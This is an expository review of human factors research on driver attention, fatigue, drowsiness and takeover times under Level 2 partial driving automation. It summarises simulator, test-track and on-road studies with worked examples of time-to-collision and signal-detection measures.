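# Human factors research on driver engagement and takeover under partial automation

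## What Level 2 asks of the driver and how researchers measure it

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and steps in whenever the system can't handle a situation. Carmakers sell it under names such as Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (General Motors), BlueCruise (Ford) and ProPILOT Assist (Nissan). Engineers call it Level 2, after the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard first published in 2014. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that could drive itself on any road a person could.

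Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, became interested in Level 2 because of the job it leaves to the driver. For most of a motorway trip, the car steers, accelerates and brakes without trouble. The driver has little physical work to do, but must notice the rare moment when the car makes a mistake and correct it within seconds. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. Much of the research is about how far that finding applies to driving, and what drivers do with their eyes, hands and minds while the system is working properly.

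### What the car does and what it leaves over

Level 2 combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centering. ACC holds a speed that the driver has chosen, slows the car to keep a set gap to a slower vehicle ahead, and speeds up again when the way is clear. Lane centering adjusts the steering continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Both descriptions come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2022), a research body funded by American car insurers. Either function alone is Level 1. Lane keeping assistance, which steers a drifting car back from the line, falls outside the scale because it acts only for a moment. Brand names don't always reflect that distinction. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) lists "lane keep assist" among the names for continuous steering.

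The standard divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. A Level 2 system controls steering and speed. It detects some things, such as a car ahead, but cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to complete that part of the work.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | When the system cannot cope |
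|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ACC or lane centering alone) | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 2 (both together) | System | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3 (conditional automation) | System | System | A person ready to drive, normally after a request |
| 4 (high automation) | System | System | System |

The driver also has to judge when the system is fit to use. By definition, Level 3 and Level 4 systems enforce their own operating limits, such as road type or weather. Level 2 systems do not have to, and Russell and colleagues point out that one meant for highways may in practice switch on anywhere with lane markings.

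SAE International assigns roles by the system's design, not the driver's performance, so a driver who has stopped watching is still the driver. PAVE, a group that educates the public about automated cars, tells lay readers in its handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". Watching need not be continuous, since the standard accepts that drivers of ordinary cars sample the road while they tune a radio or read a sign. It sets no limit on how long a glance away may last, so researchers choose their own thresholds.

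Level 2 systems differ in whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Among the cars in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Nissan and Tesla systems required hands on the wheel, while the Ford and General Motors systems allowed hands-free driving under certain conditions. When the driver steered gently within the lane, the Ford and Nissan systems kept assisting, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stopped lane centering.

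Cars check on the driver with sensors in the wheel, a camera that follows the eyes or head, or both. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed model year 2020 Tesla Model 3s, whose sensor measured turning force on the wheel, so a hand resting still did not register. Other makers use sensors that respond to touch. No sensor on the market can detect what a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about. When a driver fails the check, the car issues an attention reminder, which tells the driver to hold the wheel or look at the road. In the Teslas, the reminder began with a text message and a flashing blue light, followed by tones. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

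Hands-free use is now spreading in Europe. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, reported in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a United Nations working party had endorsed hands-off driving on motorways, provided the car checks that the driver is looking ahead. The same rules let the car begin overtaking without the driver's confirmation, but the driver remains fully responsible in law. The amendments passed in June 2026, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026), a summary from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE records that Norway's delegate had objected during the drafting that the amendments might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

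### How a takeover begins

A takeover is the driver's return to manual control. Drivers often choose to take over, for example because a lorry is about to merge, an exit is coming up, or the car is uncomfortably close to a barrier. At other times the system sends a takeover request, a signal to resume control. In a silent failure, the system makes an error and gives no warning. For example, the car may follow a faded line out of its lane or not brake for a stopped vehicle, and the driver has to notice the error.

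Chosen takeovers and silent failures are both typical of Level 2. Many takeovers are chosen because the driver decides when the system should be on, and failures are silent when the system has not recognised an event and so cannot warn of it. The two can be hard to tell apart on the road. A driver who brakes because the car does not seem to be slowing may have averted a failure, or may have braked a second before the car would have, and a recording does not always show which.

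Most takeover experiments, though, study requests under Level 3, where the person need not watch the road. Under the standard, which defines "request to intervene" for Level 3 only, the request should come early enough for a proper response. Requests are also convenient for experimenters because they provide a fixed moment from which to time the response. The results show how fast people can return to driving after an alarm, but they leave out the time a Level 2 driver needs to notice a failure that triggers no alarm.

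Published terms do not always distinguish these cases. Russell and colleagues deliberately use "request to intervene" for alerts in Level 2 cars that told drivers to put their hands back on the wheel or otherwise steer. Many of these alerts would count as attention reminders elsewhere. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of attention research, applies "partially automated driving" to Levels 1, 2 and 3 together. "Disengagement" also has two meanings. Engineers use it for the moment the automation switches off (system disengagement), while Mueller and colleagues use it for the driver's distraction, drowsiness and inattention, which are less ambiguously called driver inattention.

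### The main concepts

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare events as time spent monitoring grows. The psychologist Norman Mackworth described it in radar operators in the 1940s, and in laboratory tasks most of the decline occurs within the first 15 minutes. One proposed cause is passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do, whereas active fatigue comes from having too much. Another is mind-wandering, when thoughts drift away from the task. McWilliams and Ward found that researchers attribute much the same symptoms to passive fatigue and mind-wandering, and the two may well occur together.

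Situation awareness is noticing what is around the car, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver can notice brake lights ahead without understanding that the whole lane is stopping.

Trust is a driver's willingness to rely on the system when a mistake would have consequences. Researchers are mostly interested in whether trust matches what the system can do, since a driver may trust it too little or too much. Trust rests on a mental model, which is the driver's understanding of what the system does and where it stops working. A driver has a faulty mental model if, for example, she believes lane centering stays on while she steers but in her car it switches off.

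Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which functions are on or who is in control. The General Motors system in the IIHS survey makes this mistake easy. After the driver has steered, lane centering resumes only once the car is in the middle of the lane and the driver has stopped steering, sometimes after a lag. A driver who lets go too early may think the car is steering when it isn't.

Behavioural adaptation means changes in how people drive that a new system causes but its designers did not intend. Examples would be driving faster or starting to use a phone at the wheel.

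### Measuring attention

Much of the evidence comes from video. Trained coders mark where the driver is looking (the road, a mirror, the instrument panel, a phone) and for how long. Researchers usually summarize this as the share of time with eyes off the road and the number of off-road glances longer than two seconds. Coders also note whether zero, one or two hands are on the wheel, and which secondary (non-driving) tasks the driver is doing. Mueller and colleagues coded frame by frame, at 30 frames a second, and had second reviewers check a share of the segments. Eye-tracking cameras can automate the glance coding, although changing light interferes with them. They can also record how much of the time the eyes are closed, a common sign of drowsiness.

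Coding rules affect the results. Russell and colleagues looked for secondary tasks in 15-second windows, while an earlier large American study used 6-second windows. A longer window catches more tasks, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Russell and colleagues also counted monitoring the instrument panel as a non-driving task, although in a Level 2 car it may be part of supervising the system.

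Drivers can watch the road without paying attention, so researchers use several measures to try to assess attention more directly. In the detection response task, a small light, tone or buzz comes on every so often, and the driver responds by pressing a button strapped to a finger. Slow or missed responses suggest that the driver's attention is elsewhere. But the task was devised to gauge mental load, and overloaded drivers also respond slowly, so a delay can indicate either too much work or too little. McWilliams and Ward also worry that the repeated signals may themselves keep a bored driver alert.

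Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Researchers look for a rise in alpha waves or a weaker brain response to an occasional signal. Alpha waves are rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles a second that strengthen as attention to the outside world fades. Head movements disturb the recording, which is a problem because drivers turn their heads to check mirrors. Heart rate is easier to measure and tends to fall as people become less aroused. Questionnaires before and after a drive add the driver's own account of workload and engagement, but cannot show when attention slipped during the drive.

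### Measuring the takeover

Takeover time is the time from a takeover request or automation failure to the driver's first braking or steering action. The time budget is the time from that request or failure to the collision that would follow if nobody acted. When a driver chooses to take over, there is no request or failure to measure from, so researchers instead describe what the driver was doing in the seconds before the takeover.

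How urgent a situation is at any instant is usually expressed as time-to-collision (TTC):

TTC = gap to the vehicle ahead ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

Suppose a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) comes up behind a lorry doing 22 m/s. The gap closes at 8 m/s, so when it is 40 m, TTC is 40 ÷ 8 = 5 seconds. If ACC fails silently at that moment, the time budget is also 5 seconds. A driver who brakes after 2 seconds has 24 m left and can match the lorry's speed by slowing at about 1.3 m/s², which takes a light press on the pedal. After 4 seconds only 8 m remain, and the driver must brake three times as hard, at 4 m/s². If the vehicle ahead were stationary, the same 40 m gap would leave only 1.3 seconds.

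The TTC formula assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, and it gives no value when the gap is steady or growing. In steady traffic, researchers measure how closely a car follows with time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed. Because a quick swerve into the next lane would score well on takeover time alone, they also assess the quality of the driver's response, with measures such as the lowest TTC reached, the hardest braking and how far the car strayed in its lane.

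### Types of study and who runs them

In a driving simulator, participants sit in front of screens at a desk, in a mock-up or in a real car body, sometimes on a moving platform. The experimenter scripts the traffic so that everyone meets the same hazard at the same point. Most laboratory studies of attention use simulators, including 18 of the 20 articles in McWilliams and Ward. The University of Leeds in England and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have two of the leading European research groups. Delft has also done much of the work on haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer together and each senses the other's force on the wheel.

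Test-track studies put people in real cars on a closed road and stage a hazard, such as a soft dummy vehicle. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute has run several on its own test road. In a Wizard-of-Oz car, a hidden person simulates the automation using a second set of controls, while participants believe the car is driving itself. Researchers can use this setup to test a system that does not exist yet or make it fail at a chosen moment.

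The University of Utah has used the detection response task and EEG on public highways, in production cars with a researcher on board. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the American motoring association, funded some of the university's work and also commissions surveys and other road studies.

A naturalistic study records people's everyday driving with no experimenter in the car, a field trial lends volunteers instrumented cars for weeks of ordinary use, and many projects do both. In a study funded by the US road safety regulator, Russell and colleagues at Virginia Tech lent ten cars (model years 2015 to 2017) to 120 drivers for four weeks each. Cameras covered the road ahead and behind, the driver's face, the hands and lap, and the footwell, and the car's own data supplied speed, pedal use and lane position.

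The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs the Advanced Vehicle Technology consortium, which lends production cars to volunteers for about a month and shares its recordings with IIHS researchers. The 14 Tesla drivers studied by Mueller and colleagues came from this programme. In an earlier IIHS and MIT trial, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, ten people drove a Range Rover Evoque with ACC alone and ten drove a Volvo S90 with both ACC and lane centering.

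Researchers use surveys to ask drivers what they believe, prefer or would do. For the 2024 study of steering, IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla vehicles online. IIHS showed them videos filmed from the driver's seat, including one of a pickup with a trailer weaving in and out of the next lane, and asked whether they would steer away and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

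## Experiments on sustained monitoring, fatigue and drowsiness

Research on how people supervise automated cars dates back to studies of radar operators. During the Second World War, airborne radar operators in Britain's Royal Air Force were missing submarines late in their watches, so Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job to find out why. A pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched the dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed considerably more of the jumps after the first half hour than during it.

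In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Much of the rest is monitoring a machine that seldom fails, which Mackworth had shown people do badly. Bainbridge added that operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill to do so, and then need it in an emergency. Drivers of Level 2 cars are in much the same position.

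### Why detection declines

Psychologists have three main explanations for the vigilance decrement, and each leads to different expectations about drivers.

If watching the road uses up a limited supply of attention that does not recover during the task, drivers should find supervising the automation tiring and stressful. Their performance should also decline faster when hazards are hard to detect.

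The underload explanation is that people with little to do become less alert and put in less effort. If this is right, drivers should rate monitoring as light work and do better when the car leaves them something to do. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, argued that underload can affect attention within minutes, before fatigue builds up.

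If mind-wandering causes lapses in attention, they should come and go during a drive, and a driver interrupted during one should report thinking about something else, even while looking at the road.

These accounts overlap. McWilliams and Ward describe passive fatigue as a kind of depletion, because keeping attention on an undemanding task still takes effort. The accounts differ most clearly in how much work drivers report doing. This distinction matters in practice because a depleted driver needs a break, while an underloaded one needs more to do.

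### Watching for hazards in a simulator

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch for road hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. The participants rated the task as demanding and stressful, which favours depleted attention over underload as the explanation. Other simulator studies often support underload instead. McWilliams and Ward found that drivers tend to report less workload after automated driving than after manual driving.

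Greenlee's team ran a follow-up, described in a Rice University press release, with 60 licensed drivers who did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. The drivers had to report cars that stuck out into their lane, which the automation could not detect, and distinguish them from cars stopped safely at junctions. Their accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 percent over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes it was about 88 percent at best, so some of the misses were not caused by time spent watching.

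Detections may fall because drivers have become worse at seeing hazards or because they want to be surer before they respond. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms (responses to safe cars) as well as hits (responses to dangerous ones). Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the driver tells dangerous cars from safe ones, and the criterion, c, measures how reluctant the driver is to respond.

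d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.282. When c is zero the driver has no bias either way, and when it is positive the driver tends to hold back. Suppose a driver's performance changes like this over a long drive:

| | Start of drive | End of drive |
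|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 2% |
| z(hit rate) | 1.282 | 0.253 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.645 | −2.054 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.93 | 2.31 |
| Criterion, c | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The driver has become less sensitive and more reluctant to respond. If only sensitivity had changed, with the criterion c still at 0.18, the hit rate would have fallen to about 83%. If only the criterion had changed, it would have fallen to about 71%. Most of the drop to 60% therefore comes from reluctance, which researchers could not tell from a count of missed hazards.

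*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later simulator experiment with a different pattern of results. Greenlee's team gave the same 40-minute task to people driving manually and people supervising automation. Both groups detected fewer dangerous cars as time passed, but only the automation group also gave more false alarms and became less sensitive, meaning worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. Greater caution in responding therefore cannot explain that group's decline.

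How well drivers sustain their monitoring depends heavily on how hard the hazards are to see. In one of the Greenlee experiments, the critical car was visible for only a fifth of a second. Scanlon and colleagues used a similar task but left each parked car in view for 3.5 seconds, until the driver had passed it. The 27 participants with usable data judged almost 99% of cars correctly over a full hour, with or without automation. Under automation they responded a little faster at first and slowed to about the manual level after 20 minutes, but the difference from manual driving was not reliable in any single ten-minute period. A stopped lorry on a real motorway is usually visible for much longer than a fifth of a second, so the steep declines in Greenlee's experiments probably apply more to hazards that appear suddenly or are easy to misjudge.

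When drivers' attention leaves the road ahead, it can shift to other parts of the scene rather than turn inward. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, had 27 volunteers drive past billboards in a simulator, for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with automation, then gave them a surprise memory test. Under automation, people were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise the logos later. They took in more of the scene, including parts irrelevant to safety, which spare attention would predict but mind-wandering alone would not. The result therefore fits the underload account better than the depletion account.

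### Brain activity and eye closure

Scanlon and colleagues' experiment was mostly about fatigue. Each participant drove a simulator for an hour manually and an hour with automation, at night, with only 80 to 100 metres of road visible. The simulator held the speed at 80 km/h in both conditions, so manual drivers only had to steer against gusts of wind. In every ten-minute period, participants had their eyes closed for at least twice as long under automation as when driving manually. Their alpha power was also higher under automation, a sign of weaker attention to the outside world. They rated the workload lower with automation, at 7.0 against 8.2 on a 20-point scale.

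Alpha power rose during both drives, but the gap between them did not widen reliably. Automation seems to have lowered alertness from the start, as the underload account predicts, while time on the road lowered it further in both conditions. The participants may not have noticed the difference in alertness. Their sleepiness ratings were only slightly higher after the automated hour (4.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), a difference that could be due to chance.

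Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, studied when fatigue sets in. They divided 48 drivers into four groups, who drove either manually or with automation, on either a monotonous highway or a varied route with towns, tunnels and bends. About once a minute, a picture appeared at the side of the screen and the driver had to brake. Between 30 and 40 minutes into the drive, drivers with automation took 1.77 seconds to respond and got 81% of responses right, compared with 1.41 seconds and 93% for manual drivers. On the monotonous highway, drivers with automation also had higher alpha power than manual drivers.

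Zhang and colleagues concluded that passive fatigue begins after about 40 minutes, but all three differences disappeared between 40 and 50 minutes and came back in the last ten. Fatigue that has set in should not disappear for ten minutes and then return, and with only 12 drivers in each group, the differences may be partly due to chance. The drivers also pulled over every ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire, which may have refreshed them. Other researchers whom Zhang and colleagues cite put the onset at 15 to 42 minutes, depending on whether they judged fatigue by facial expressions or eye movements. The results from the varied route are more informative. Automation made no difference to alpha power there at any stage, which suggests that the combination of automation and a dull road makes drivers drowsy.

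Researchers disagree about what another brain rhythm, frontal theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), measures. Scanlon and colleagues found more of it under automation and read it as a sign of fatigue. The Utah researchers use it to measure mental effort, which would make the same result a sign of harder work. *Neural signatures of engagement in driving* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that manual driving should produce more theta than passive watching, because the driver keeps predicting and correcting. Until researchers agree, alpha power and eye closure are safer evidence.

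### Drowsiness

Fatigue from monotony can turn into sleepiness. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports three simulator studies at NASA's Ames Research Center, with 59 people in total. Each person drove manually for about 48 minutes and spent the same time supervising a self-driving car, with hands on the wheel but no control over the car. Electrodes near the eyes picked up slow rolling movements, which occur as people fall asleep.

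| Study | Slow rolling eye movements, manual | Slow rolling eye movements, supervising | Sleepiness afterwards (1–9), manual | Sleepiness afterwards (1–9), supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Repeat | 0.8 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| With the driver's own music | 0.8 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.9 |

In the two studies without music, people also had more than twice as many lapses on a reaction-time test after supervising. Music removed that difference but not the increase in slow eye movements or the sleepiness. The participants had followed their usual routines and were sleeping only about six hours a night. Flynn-Evans and colleagues therefore argue that supervising exposed the effects of too little sleep, which manual driving had suppressed, rather than causing the sleepiness itself. Consistent with this explanation, people in the repeat study who slept less had more slow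 eye movements while supervising. The first study showed only a weak trend in that direction, and the music study showed none.

A road experiment supports the idea that a driver's prior sleep affects sleepiness more than automation does. In *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021) tested 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway, by day after a full night's sleep and at night when short of sleep. Night driving made them markedly sleepier on every kind of measure, including ratings, blinks, pupil size and heart rate. Level 2 automation made them slightly sleepier, mostly at night, and had little or no effect on alert drivers during the day.

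Because the night drivers were also short of sleep, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the hour and lost sleep. The two often occur together, and a tired driver at night may be especially tempted to let the car steer. Some Tesla users interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023) said they had fallen asleep with Autopilot on. Ahlström and colleagues leave open whether help with steering and speed makes up for the added sleepiness. A drowsy driver steering manually may drift out of the lane. Lane centering would usually prevent this, but nobody would be watching for what it misses.

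### The Utah road experiments

In *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020) at the University of Utah looked for the same loss of attention on public motorways and mostly did not find it. They tested 71 people aged 21 to 64 who had no experience of partial automation. Participants drove a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 or a Volvo XC90 of model year 2018 or 2019, and many drove several of these on different days. Each drive lasted about 20 minutes. The two roads were I-15, which was straight and busy, and I-80, which was quieter and more winding. While driving, participants did the detection response task, responding to a buzz on the arm that came every three to five seconds.

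With automation on, average response time rose from 474 to 486 milliseconds, and the share of buzzes answered fell from 96% to 95%. Alpha power fell slightly, and drivers said they felt a little more nervous and more excited. Strayer and colleagues concluded that the novices paid slightly more attention to the road under automation. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Either boredom or busyness could explain the slower responses, so the conclusion depends on the drivers' own reports and on alpha power, where the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

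Members of the team analysed the data from these 71 drivers again and found no difference. McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023), in *This is your brain on autopilot*, detected no change in theta or alpha power. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, found none in heart rate, its variability or response time. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect of automation. The values were between 0.0002 and 0.0004, so the data were thousands of times more likely under the model without the effect. These values somewhat overstate the evidence against an effect, because the larger model also contained several interactions with age and vehicle, and the method penalises unneeded terms, but any effect on these novices was small.

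Lohani and colleagues, however, cite studies in real traffic by Biondi and colleagues (2018) and Heikoop and colleagues (2019) as evidence that automation can reduce the demands on the driver.

The 71 drivers were all new to the technology, and people often pay close attention to something new. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, therefore tested 30 other novices twice. Between the sessions, the drivers used a Level 2 car for their daily commute for six to eight weeks. Average response times to the buzz, in milliseconds, were:

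| Road and session | Manual | Automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-15 (straighter), before practice | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| I-15 (straighter), after practice | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| I-80 (winding), before practice | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| I-80 (winding), after practice | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Strayer and colleagues take the slower responses under automation to mean that supervising the car was harder work than driving it. That explanation is more convincing here than boredom, which should have slowed responses most on the easy road and after weeks of practice. The opposite happened. Practice more than halved the slowing on the straighter road, which the researchers interpret as drivers giving less attention to the driving task, but barely changed it on the winding road. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) report the same experiment in a journal article, *This is your brain on autopilot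 2.0*. Their EEG recordings showed no effect of either automation or practice.

Drivers may have pressed the button faster after practice because they had learned what to check and needed less effort to do it, so faster presses don't necessarily mean that they would miss a hazard. Even after practice, they responded more slowly with automation than without. The analysis used about 58,000 buzzes but only 30 people. It allowed for some drivers being slower overall but assumed that automation slowed them all by the same amount, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

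### Why simulator and road results differ

The results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Drivers in the Greenlee experiments had to find hazards, while the Utah drivers responded to a buzzer. The Utah researchers also left out stretches with unusual events, such as pulling over for an emergency vehicle. The Utah results therefore show how hard people were working and how alert they were, but not whether they would have noticed a silent failure.

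Drivers also face far more events in simulators than on real roads. In Scanlon and colleagues' simulator, a parked car appeared every five seconds or so, and about one in seven stuck out into the lane, or nearly a hundred hazards an hour. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of an automated car on public roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at 65 mph. Simulator drivers have to make far more judgements, which may tire them sooner, but they also know that another hazard is coming. A commuter who has gone weeks without a hazard has less reason to expect one, and an experiment of an hour or two cannot reproduce that.

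The drives also differed in length. Each Utah drive lasted about 20 minutes, with a break before the next. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, automation had no clear effect on response times or alpha power until after half an hour. If fatigue takes that long to develop, the Utah drives were too short to detect it. The buzzer may also have helped keep people awake. Drive length cannot fully explain the different results, however, because Scanlon and colleagues found higher alpha power in the first ten minutes.

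Strayer and colleagues suggest that drivers stay more engaged on a real motorway than in a simulator because a real mistake can kill. They cite Weaver and colleagues (2022), who repeatedly asked drivers what they were thinking about and found no significant increase in mind-wandering under automation. A real road also has more to look at than the dark one in Scanlon's experiment, and in Zhang's experiment a varied route removed the effect on alpha power. Ahlström's daytime results are consistent with this, since rested drivers on a real motorway were hardly sleepier with automation.

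The effects of danger and novelty are hard to separate in the first Utah experiment because every driver was on a real road and new to the system. In the second, the danger stayed the same while the novelty wore off. The extra effort shrank on the easier road, so some of the novices' attentiveness there was probably due to novelty. Both experiments also had a researcher in the passenger seat. People rarely doze or pick up a phone beside someone who is studying their attention, even after six weeks of practice with the system.

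## Simulator experiments on how quickly drivers take over

Drivers whose attention has faded can still avoid a crash if they have enough time to recover. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators, to find out how much time they need. Most of the experiments involve Level 3 takeover requests.

### The standard experiment

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, used a design that many later studies adopted. They put 32 BMW employees in a full car body on a moving platform. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it prompted them to take over. To keep participants' eyes off the road, the researchers gave them a visual task for 30 seconds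 at a time, with one-minute breaks. Half did the task on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console.

After about 14 minutes, while the participant was busy with the task, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident blocking the right-hand lane. At the same moment, the participant's car issued a takeover request with a tone and an icon on the instrument panel. Drivers could brake to a stop or steer into the middle lane, which was empty. Half had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7.

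Gold and colleagues timed the driver's first deliberate action, which they defined as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. They treated anything smaller as accidental or as steadying the car. Each participant encountered the accident only once, so nobody could learn to expect it.

Experimenters still use this design. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (2025), for example, the test rig issued the takeover request when time-to-collision (TTC) fell to 4 or 5 seconds, at speeds of 60, 80 and 100 km/h.

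### Shorter and longer time budgets

Drivers in the BMW simulator acted later when they had more time. On average, those who braked did so after 2.06 seconds with the 5-second budget and 3.10 seconds with the 7-second budget, and those who steered did so after 2.27 and 3.65 seconds. Thirteen other people drove the same route manually and came upon the accident without any alert. Those with 5 seconds to react did so in about 1.2 seconds on average, based on only four people.

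Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeover time and time budgets. Among the experiments they list are those of Gold and colleagues, Dogan and colleagues (2021), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024):

| Experiment | Speed (km/h) | Time budgets tested (s) | Mean takeover times (s) |
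|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| Dogan and colleagues | 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Huang and Pitts | 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| Shahini and colleagues | 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu and colleagues | 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

With a time budget of 7 seconds instead of 5, the average driver in the BMW simulator responded about 0.8 seconds later but still had about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. At 120 km/h (33 metres per second), the average driver with 5 seconds was 97 metres from the accident when they responded and would have had to brake hard, at about 5.7 m/s², to stop in time. With 7 seconds, the average driver had 137 metres left and would have needed about 4.1 m/s².

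Even with 7 seconds to take over, the drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment braked and swerved harder than the manual drivers did, and few looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Many researchers have since used 7 seconds as the time budget for a distracted driver, but Gold and colleagues did not show that it is enough.

In the experiments reviewed by Liang and colleagues, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. This range partly reflects which budgets each team chose to test. Of the nine teams in the review's table that compared two or more budgets, six recommended the longest one they tried, so an even longer one might have worked better.

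Liang and colleagues argue that no single budget can suit every driver and situation. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the experiments they used for this calculation, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also warn against very long budgets, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. A Level 2 car could use this scheme only for problems it can predict, such as the end of a mapped road.

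### Takeovers without time pressure

Most takeover requests on real roads need not be emergencies. For example, a car approaching its motorway exit can ask the driver to take over well in advance. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control without time pressure. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes the experiment in full.

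Twenty-six people drove at 70 mph in moderate traffic in a stationary simulator built from a Jaguar. On one drive they monitored the automation, and on another they read *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and an icon prompted them to resume control or hand it back. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

| | Monitoring | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest takeover time | 1.98 s | 3.18 s |
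| Median | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Longest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time, but the longest delay came from a driver with no secondary task. At 70 mph, the car travelled about 800 metres during that delay. The drivers could expect a request at least every 45 seconds, which should have made them quicker than someone interrupted after an hour. However, they switched modes using two buttons on a tablet in the centre console, and reaching for a button may take longer than pressing a pedal.

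These times show how long people choose to take, so they don't measure how long people need in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton were more concerned about designers making the opposite mistake of applying emergency response times to routine handovers. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned that a lead time of about seven seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when they didn't need to.

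### What affects takeover time

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, had an overall mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

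To isolate the effect of each factor, the team compared conditions within the same experiment:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
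| Request with sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |
| Request with vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |

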